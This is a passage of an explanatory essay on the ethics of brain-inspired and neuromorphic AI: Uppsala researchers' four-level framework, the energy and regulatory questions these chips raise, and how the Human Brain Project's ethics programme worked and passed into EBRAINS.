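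Brain inspiration is a matter of degree. Deep neural networks, which underlie most current AI, have layers that loosely follow the brain's sensory areas. Yet the paper treats systems like ChatGPT as traditional AI, which closer imitation of the brain might improve. The unclear boundary between traditional and brain-inspired AI makes it harder to say which ethical issues are unique to brain-inspired AI.

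### Why the brain may be a poor model

Farisco and colleagues disagree with researchers who argue that, since the brain is our main example of intelligence, AI should obey biological constraints until we understand what intelligence is. They point out that Alan Turing proposed testing for intelligent behaviour without first settling what intelligence is. Some features of the brain may also reflect the materials evolution had available. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes, but copper carries signals better than a cell membrane does, so a chip may not need spikes.

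Backpropagation, which trains a network by working backwards from its errors to adjust each weight, is another example. The brain probably doesn't do exactly this, yet networks trained this way have matched or beaten people at particular tasks. Farisco and colleagues suspect that we favour the brain partly because we find it hard to imagine any other kind of intelligence, and they warn that a close copy could reproduce the faults that make human intelligence dangerous. They have also used the brain as a benchmark when looking for evidence of artificial consciousness, which is compatible with rejecting the brain as a blueprint.

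Later progress in AI has strengthened this warning. The 2024 paper describes AI as narrow and likely to fail outside the conditions of its training, and ChatGPT as brittle and trained only on text. None of these descriptions fits the leading models of late 2026, which also handle images and sound. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. These gains came mainly from large networks trained by backpropagation on conventional chips.

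The argument that AI must imitate the brain more closely to become general has weakened considerably, but the argument based on energy use has not. METR's figures also do not show that a model can keep learning after its training ends, as a brain does.

### How a neuromorphic chip can save energy

The membrane of a neuron holds an electric charge that leaks away. Without new input, the voltage falls by the same proportion in each equal interval:

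V(t) = V₀e^(−t/τ)

Here V₀ is the starting voltage, and τ (tau) is the time the voltage takes to fall to about 37% of V₀. A digital computer can simulate this decay by reading the voltage from memory, multiplying it by a fixed fraction and storing the result at each time step. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, a million simulated neurons need ten billion updates a second. Each update uses energy, much of it to move numbers between memory and processor.

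An analogue neuromorphic chip can use a capacitor, a component that stores charge. When the capacitor discharges through a resistor, its voltage follows the same curve, and engineers set τ by choosing the two components. The chip doesn't have to calculate the decay, because it is a physical process in the circuit. With a small τ, the decay is much faster than in a real neuron.

Analogue circuits do not automatically save energy, because a digital program can skip the idle steps and calculate the decay only when a new signal arrives. Analogue circuits also vary slightly from one to the next, so engineers have to calibrate them or design around the differences. Some neuromorphic systems save further energy by keeping memory and computation in the same place, or by encoding information in the timing of spikes. Farisco and colleagues say that researchers still need to explore whether spike timing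 works at large scale.

According to the paper, lower power use would reduce carbon emissions and running costs, so more people could own competitive AI hardware and process sensitive information themselves instead of sending it to a company's servers. But cheaper computing may also lead people to do more of it, which could raise total emissions. The paper also notes that developing these systems takes a lot of money and experts from several fields, which perhaps only rich companies can bring together, so ownership might not spread. It doesn't examine which effect would be stronger.

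### Four levels of practical issues

Farisco and colleagues sort the practical issues into four levels, and list possible benefits and risks of brain-inspired AI at each:

| Level | What it concerns | Possible benefit | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How the AI works | Lower energy use; faster optimisation | Designers leave out a brain feature that the system needs |
| Instrumental | How people use it | Uses for which energy or learning limits rule out other AI | New crimes such as "brain hacking" |
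| Relational | How people see AI and themselves | Warmer attitudes to AI | Misplaced trust; unsettled beliefs about human uniqueness |
| Societal | Wider costs and consequences | Cheaper, more accessible products | More power for a few companies |

There is some technical evidence for the operational risk. Many models treat a neuron as a single point and ignore its branches, which may make it harder for a network to learn concepts built from simpler ones. A network without the brain's rhythmic activity can assign too much confidence to one solution and fail to explore others.

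The paper's best example is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use. One way to achieve this is to imitate curiosity. The system receives an internal reward, much as children do at play, for finding something new or surprising or for mastering a skill. This leads it to seek knowledge it lacks. Imitating attention also helps by reducing the information the system has to process.

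Suppose a hospital buys a robot that delivers medicines and learns in this way. At the operational level, it copes better than a fixed program when a ward moves its beds, but its settings soon differ from the ones the hospital tested, so staff find its failures harder to predict or explain. At the instrumental level, the hospital can therefore use the robot in more places, but nurses have less control over it. At the relational level, some staff come to rely on the robot because it adapts well, while others feel less capable by comparison. At the societal level, such machines could benefit many employers but might replace people even in creative work, leaving humans with less say over what happens.

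Following one technical feature through the four levels is useful because it connects an engineer's decision to effects that the engineer may never see. The relational level can also include users who wrongly believe that a chatbot cares about them. But the method doesn't estimate how likely or serious any effect is, so the hospital would still not know whether to buy the robot. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* (2026) argues that ethical evaluation should always begin with a specific use and the values of that field, not with AI in general. For example, continual learning could change how a hospital robot recognises patients or how it avoids furniture, and the change in recognising patients matters far more.

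### Questions about goals and concepts

In addition to the practical issues, Farisco and colleagues raise foundational ones about the reasons for building brain-inspired AI and its effect on our moral concepts.

Some of these are about goals, because people disagree about what counts as an improvement in AI. The paper suggests that people in individualistic cultures may give priority to privacy, and people in more collective cultures to shared security. They might then disagree about whether making a system better at recognising faces in a crowd is an improvement or a step backwards. Developers who aim at general intelligence should also ask what it includes. Farisco and colleagues think that general intelligence without the emotional and social side of human intelligence could be limited and even dangerous.

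Other questions are about concepts, above all moral agency, the ability to tell right from wrong and choose goals accordingly. If engineers reproduced the brain processes behind this ability, would the machine be a moral agent, and would we think differently about ourselves? The paper described this prospect as remote because AI was too narrow and inflexible. That reason no longer holds, although a system can be very capable without being a moral agent. The question now applies to conventional AI too, so it is less specific to brain-inspired systems. It would still be specific to them if moral agency depended on emotions that only a brain-like machine could have, but according to the paper, researchers still disagree about whether moral agency is mainly emotional or cognitive.

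### Are the risks new?

Farisco and colleagues conclude that brain-inspired AI raises new practical and foundational issues and worsens some old ones. Most of the practical risks they list support only the weaker claim, that it worsens old issues. Opacity, misplaced trust, job losses and concentrated power all come with conventional AI, and the paper acknowledges that unequal access does too. Its other case study, on language, lists harder-to-test systems, invasions of privacy, and the replacement of people in journalism and coding. Conventional language models raise all of these issues without imitating the brain more closely.

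Brain hacking means accessing someone's mental states without authorisation or interfering with them. This risk is less specific to brain-inspired AI than it looks, because neuroscience and medical technology could supply both the knowledge of the brain and the device that a criminal would need.

A few ethical issues depend on copying the brain. Designers who calibrate a system on adult brains may miss how differently young brains change and learn, a bias that other AI can't have in this form. The label "brain-inspired" may itself persuade people that a machine works the way they do. And if consciousness depends on biological detail, a closer copy gives us more reason to worry about artificial suffering.

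*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) argues that AI ethics treats too many developments as pressing moral problems. It criticizes the field as a whole, but the same objection could apply to a table with a risk in every row. The 2024 paper applies its method only to its own two examples, which are general abilities rather than actual products. Salles and Farisco, who both worked on it, cite it in their paper later that year but don't use the four levels. A better test would be to apply the method to one neuromorphic device and see whether doing so reveals a risk that the makers had missed.

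### Joining two fields, and regulating the hardware

Salles and Farisco argue that neuroethics and AI ethics should work together because their subjects increasingly overlap. Companies use AI to interpret signals from the brain, and both fields rely on words such as "intelligence" and "autonomy". Salles and Farisco call for "responsible conceptualisation", which means clarifying such words to improve both the science and the ethical debate. For example, researchers use "digital twin" for computer models that reproduce only particular brain functions, but the public may imagine a complete copy of someone's brain.

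Salles and Farisco also want the two fields to pay more attention to culture. People who try to write global rules often assume that everyone understands the key concepts and problems in the same way, and some communities may see such rules as a kind of colonialism. Salles and Farisco admit they don't know how to reconcile attention to culture with the need for some common governance.

The paper's case for joint governance is clearest when the technologies are used together. A device may record brain activity without its user noticing, and AI may then find sensitive information in the recording that the user never agreed to reveal. Rules that cover only the device or only the software could miss this. But the paper doesn't identify a law that fails in this way.

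Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, are more specific about neuromorphic systems. They work outside the Uppsala group, and argue that regulators rely on three assumptions that such systems break:

- More computation means more risk. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of conventional AI, to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". Neuromorphic chips that compute with spikes have no exact equivalent.
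- Auditors can inspect a model's weights. On some neuromorphic chips the weights keep changing during use, and may be hard to record or copy.
- Developers can document the training data. A system that learns continuously from its surroundings has no separate training set, so it is unclear who has consented and where a bias came from.

The last two points are the best evidence that neuromorphic AI raises a new practical problem. Conventional software could also learn continuously, but its operators can usually save a copy at any moment and examine it, which may not be possible with an analogue chip that changes as it runs.

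The evidence on computation is weaker. Kashif and colleagues cite a test in which IBM's NorthPole chip was about 73 times more energy-efficient than an Nvidia H100 at running a language model. But the Nvidia chip handled one request at a time while NorthPole handled 28, and chips like Nvidia's are much more efficient when they process many requests together. The test also used a model that was already trained. The EU threshold counts the computation used in training, so running a model on a more efficient chip afterwards would not help its developer avoid the rule.

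Kashif and colleagues propose two new measures. The first is the energy a chip needs to produce an output on a standard task. This would help buyers compare chips, but it is a poor indicator of danger, since an efficient system can still do harm. The second is a weight-change ratio, the number of connections that changed during a given period divided by the total number. If 2 million out of 100 million connections changed, the ratio would be 0.02. A sudden rise could alert the operator to new learning or tampering without revealing the weights. The ratio does not measure the size or effect of the changes, so a small change that made the hospital robot confuse two patients might go undetected.

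## From ethical analysis to research practice and EBRAINS

HBP scientists could easily ignore a paper in a philosophy journal, so to influence their work, the Ethics and Society subproject (SP12) also wrote recommendations for the project's managers and set up procedures for handling ethical issues as they arose.

SP12 first had to choose which issues to work on. One proposal was to list every ethical issue the HBP might raise and prepare a position on each. The group rejected this "laundry list" because it could be endless, and instead mapped the issues under discussion and picked a few for joint study. Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University, the HBP's ethics director, says in Bitsch's essay collection *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023) that all the categories on the map still mattered at the end, so he would now argue more strongly for a list. AI complicates this argument, because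 by his own account the team did not have its ethics in view early on.

### The three Opinions

SP12 published its joint studies as "Opinions". Each combined conceptual analysis with social research and consultation, and ended with recommendations to the HBP's governing bodies and others. An action plan was meant to follow each one.

The HBP wanted to analyse hospital records to find "signatures" of brain diseases, but patients had not necessarily agreed to this use of their data. In the HBP's 2017 *Opinion and Action Plan on Data Protection and Privacy*, Salles and six co-authors recommended designing privacy into the project's systems and using a formal privacy model when anonymising records. One well-known model, k-anonymity, requires each record to match at least k − 1 others on details such as age and postcode, so that someone who knows these details cannot narrow the search to fewer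 than k records. The Opinion also recommended that the HBP respect privacy concerns that the law did not cover. Citizens had discussed data protection and privacy at meetings in six countries in February 2016, according to the HBP's *Citizen meeting*.

This Opinion has the clearest record of implementation. The HBP's managers approved a working group on data governance, a manual of data policies and a data protection officer. Damian Eke of De Montfort University reports in Bitsch's collection that the HBP and EBRAINS also have committees that review access requests, and that they encrypt data and replace names with codes. However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, would have required some of this anyway. Eke also acknowledges that discussions of data governance have neglected bias and the lack of diversity in research data.

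The Opinion on dual use followed in 2018. EU rules required the HBP to work only on civil applications, but a researcher could obey them and still produce something that a government later misused. The line between civil and military use is also a poor guide to harm, since an army may use a technology to treat the wounded and a civilian government may use it to spy on people. The Opinion therefore defined "dual use research of concern" as brain research or brain-inspired computing for political, security, intelligence or military use, if it could threaten people's peace, health, safety or well-being, or if the researchers do it without responsible regard to such uses. The second condition gives scientists a reason to think about misuse early, but the definition leaves open how much thought is enough.

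In 2017, Uppsala contributed a background report by Evers, Farisco, Salles and the neuroscientist James Giordano, and Evers and Salles helped write the Opinion. The consultation reached 2,289 citizens in 12 countries, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*. The Opinion recommended continuous scrutiny of brain research and more training for scientists. According to Research Professional News, it also called for stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses and warned that open science makes it difficult to control how others apply brain research. This is a problem for EBRAINS, which exists to share data and tools.

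While SP12 was preparing the Opinion, it tried a way of getting scientists to think about misuse. *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023) describes two workshops in 2017 and 2018 with laboratories whose research seemed likely to raise concerns. The organisers limited attendance to about 20, promised confidentiality, and worked closely with doctoral students and early-career researchers, who do most of the laboratory work. At the scientists' suggestion, the groups discussed scenarios in the style of science fiction, which were close enough to the participants' research to provoke them but distant enough for them to criticise freely. Afterwards the teams changed how they reported the possible effects of their work. The workshops also led to a recommendation that laboratories discuss ethical concerns every year.

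In December 2018 the HBP's directorate set up a Dual Use Working Group to carry out the Opinion's recommendations. Most of its members were Ethics Rapporteurs, who were researchers, engineers or managers in each part of the project and wrote a one-page report on ethical issues every year. About 15 people usually met online for an hour every two months. Inga Ulnicane of De Montfort University co-chaired the group, as she notes in *Governance of dual-use research in the EU* (2020).

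Ulnicane and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Rapporteurs had little time for the task. Some surveyed their colleagues, but those who still thought of dual use as a military matter could answer that their research had no dual-use issues. Other researchers replied that anything can be misused, and some may have kept quiet for fear of harming their work. Ulnicane and colleagues describe changes in what researchers discuss and report, but they don't describe any experiment that the group stopped or redesigned.

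In 2019, SP12 began work on the Human Brain Project's *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which was published in 2021. Evers, Farisco and Salles were among its eleven authors. Achim Rosemann of De Montfort University explains in Bitsch's collection that the last three of its six recommendations set an agenda for further research on the commercial use of the HBP's AI work and on sharing that work with companies and research organisations in Europe and overseas. The team followed up these three recommendations with interviews, a survey of the HBP's AI researchers and a workshop in November 2022 on brain-inspired AI and robotics.

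Half of the recommendations were therefore to do research, and that research led to more recommendations, this time for HBP scientists and EBRAINS. A project can follow such advice without changing any AI system.

### The reorganisation of 2020

In April 2020 the HBP replaced its twelve remaining subprojects with nine work packages, which ended SP12. Bitsch led a new work package on RRI, with Salles as her deputy. The package included Salles's task on neuroethics and engagement, Stahl's work on ethics support, and measures on gender and diversity. The HBP also placed tasks in philosophy, neuroethics, stakeholder engagement and data governance inside the scientific work packages.

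In their preface to the Human Brain Project bibliography, Evers and Bitsch call this "a sign of success" that only collaboration across the whole project could have achieved. Their claim has some merit. The HBP was narrowing its research at the time and could have cut the ethics work, but it had philosophers work alongside the scientists. Ulnicane and colleagues found that they could not identify relevant concerns without detailed knowledge of the research, which is easier to get from inside the project.

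The HBP dissolved every subproject, including the scientific ones, to concentrate on building EBRAINS, so the end of SP12 is weak evidence of how much the scientists valued it. The Foresight Lab at King's College London, which had studied where HBP research might lead, also finished its work for the project in 2020, although the new work package still included foresight.

A philosopher embedded in a scientific work package can raise questions before the scientists settle on a design, but also depends on their cooperation every day and may find it harder to object.

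### How much the ethics work changed

The best evidence of improvement concerns compliance with ethical rules. William Knight, who worked on ethics support, recalls in Bitsch's collection that early attempts to manage ethics in the HBP received unsatisfactory reviews. The team then collected details of every research task (more than 100 in the final phase) and met scientists from each work package every year. In May 2022 the European Commission's review gave the HBP's ethics the top rating, "excellent", for the first time. The HBP had evidently learned to keep track of its obligations, but the rating is weak evidence of whether philosophical analysis changed any research.

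Women held 16% of the HBP's scientific leadership positions in September 2017 and 36% in January 2022. Karin Grasenick and Pilar Flores Romero, who worked on the project's equality measures, take this as proof that their approach succeeded. Without a comparison with similar projects, it is hard to know how much of the rise was due to these measures rather than to the reorganisation or wider trends.

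The clearest case in which SP12 affected the HBP's science was unplanned. It came about because social scientists in the Foresight Lab got people to talk to one another, without an Opinion or a philosophical argument. In June 2015, when many neuroscientists still distrusted the project, the lab brought HBP modellers together with outside researchers at a workshop in Switzerland. The lab's members write in Bitsch's collection that this work started a conversation with the developers of The Virtual Brain, a simulation platform that later joined the HBP and became a key component.

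The same researchers conclude that they made some HBP scientists more aware of ethical issues, but that foresight still needs a way to influence what scientists choose to study. Timing was part of the problem, because SP12 was there from the start of the HBP, but the project's brain simulation work in Lausanne and two lines of neuromorphic hardware went back to 2005. The philosophers also had limited funding. Evers puts their share at about 1.25% of the HBP's budget, which would be roughly €5 million of the EU's contribution over ten years.

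Being paid by the HBP could have discouraged ethicists from criticising it, but some did. Dudai and Evers published their doubts about the project's prospects in 2014, when it was already under attack, and the Foresight Lab's complaints appeared in a collection that the HBP's own grant paid for. But the insiders' criticism in that collection is mostly about the ethics programme. An ethicist can more easily admit that RRI lacked influence than say that the science on which everyone's funding depends should not go ahead.

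The HBP also had unpaid outside advisers. It appointed two ethics committees in 2014 and merged them into an Ethics Advisory Board in 2015. Three early members, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, write in Bitsch's collection that their mandate was vague and that a small group of volunteers could not keep up with such a large project. They never had a complete view of the personal data HBP teams were collecting. But they helped set up a system for registering concerns and get an ombudsperson appointed.

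However, they found no effective way to deal with the project's excessive optimism or the sense that it was "too big to fail", which gives people a reason to leave organisational problems alone. They think the ethics work probably also promised too much.

The paid ethicists thus had better access to the research, and the unpaid advisers had more independence. Bringedal and colleagues suggest that future projects could pay advisers while protecting their independence, and should define the advisers' task before they start. Roles also need to stay separate. Two members of the advisory board co-wrote the data protection Opinion, which would have made it awkward for them to judge that policy later.

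Bitsch and Salles also invited outsiders to comment. René von Schomberg, a leading theorist of RRI, credits the HBP with contributing to responsible brain research, but thinks it has yet to address its effect on responsible innovation. Judy Illes, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, warns scholars against overstating what ethical codes can achieve. These cautions are useful, but short essays by invited guests do not replace an independent evaluation of the programme.

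### What passed into EBRAINS

EBRAINS took over the HBP's process for checking ethics compliance, and the ethics team also left it an online Ethics and Society Toolkit. One part of the toolkit, the HBP's *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, helps researchers look for worrying uses of their work by taking them through anticipation, reflection, engagement and action.

The team also developed 17 training modules on subjects from neuroethics to commercialisation. George Ogoh of De Montfort University reports in Bitsch's collection that attendance had exceeded the target of 150 by 70% six months before the training was due to end. More than 90% of respondents to the feedback surveys were satisfied, but usually only about half of the participants responded.

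The toolkit is in tension with what the team had learned about dual use. Ulnicane and colleagues, including Salles, had resisted checklists and argued that a standard toolkit cannot cover the varied issues in a project like the HBP. Their own method relied on conversations between scientists and ethicists who knew the research. A toolkit can prompt such conversations but cannot replace them. Ogoh expects that future users will have difficulty finding the training materials or seeing their relevance unless EBRAINS directs them to the materials or requires their use. In a 2023 article summarised in the Human Brain Project bibliography, Stahl and Bitsch likewise accept that toolkits can preserve this work only if institutions support them.

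Some people also provided continuity between the HBP and EBRAINS. In early 2021 the HBP's RRI leaders formed a task force to pass on their experience. Its eleven members included Evers, Salles and Paweł Świeboda, who ran both the HBP and EBRAINS. The task force wrote an ethics and society vision, and EBRAINS lists 14 outside experts, from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the OECD, who attended a meeting on it. The EBRAINS board adopted the vision, and the task force helped to design an Ethics and Society Committee to advise on putting it into practice.

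Between autumn 2021 and summer 2022, the HBP consulted more than 450 citizens in six countries about brain data. They recommended that an independent European board oversee and control how researchers collect, access and share the data, which a committee that advises EBRAINS does not have the power to do.

According to EBRAINS, the committee had eight members in May 2025, none of them from Uppsala. Ulnicane, by then at the University of Cambridge, was the only member from the HBP's ethics team. Two other members, Illes and the ethicist Marcello Ienca, had some connection to the HBP's work because they had been among the outside experts at the earlier meeting.

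In March 2026 the committee published *Mind Your Mind*, a guide to protecting one's brain data, with the International Brain Initiative's Neuroethics Working Group, which Ienca leads. On 20 March, EBRAINS and the working group held a public webinar on the subject. The guide and webinar address the public's use of neurotechnology. The task force had also wanted the committee to deal with ethical issues in EBRAINS's own activities, which is closer to what SP12 tried to do inside the HBP.

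Uppsala researchers have also continued to publish through EBRAINS, including an interactive "live paper" on disorders of consciousness. Live papers supplement ordinary articles by letting readers explore the data or models behind them. Publishing this way keeps some of the group's research visible to EBRAINS users, but it doesn't give the group a say in how EBRAINS is run.
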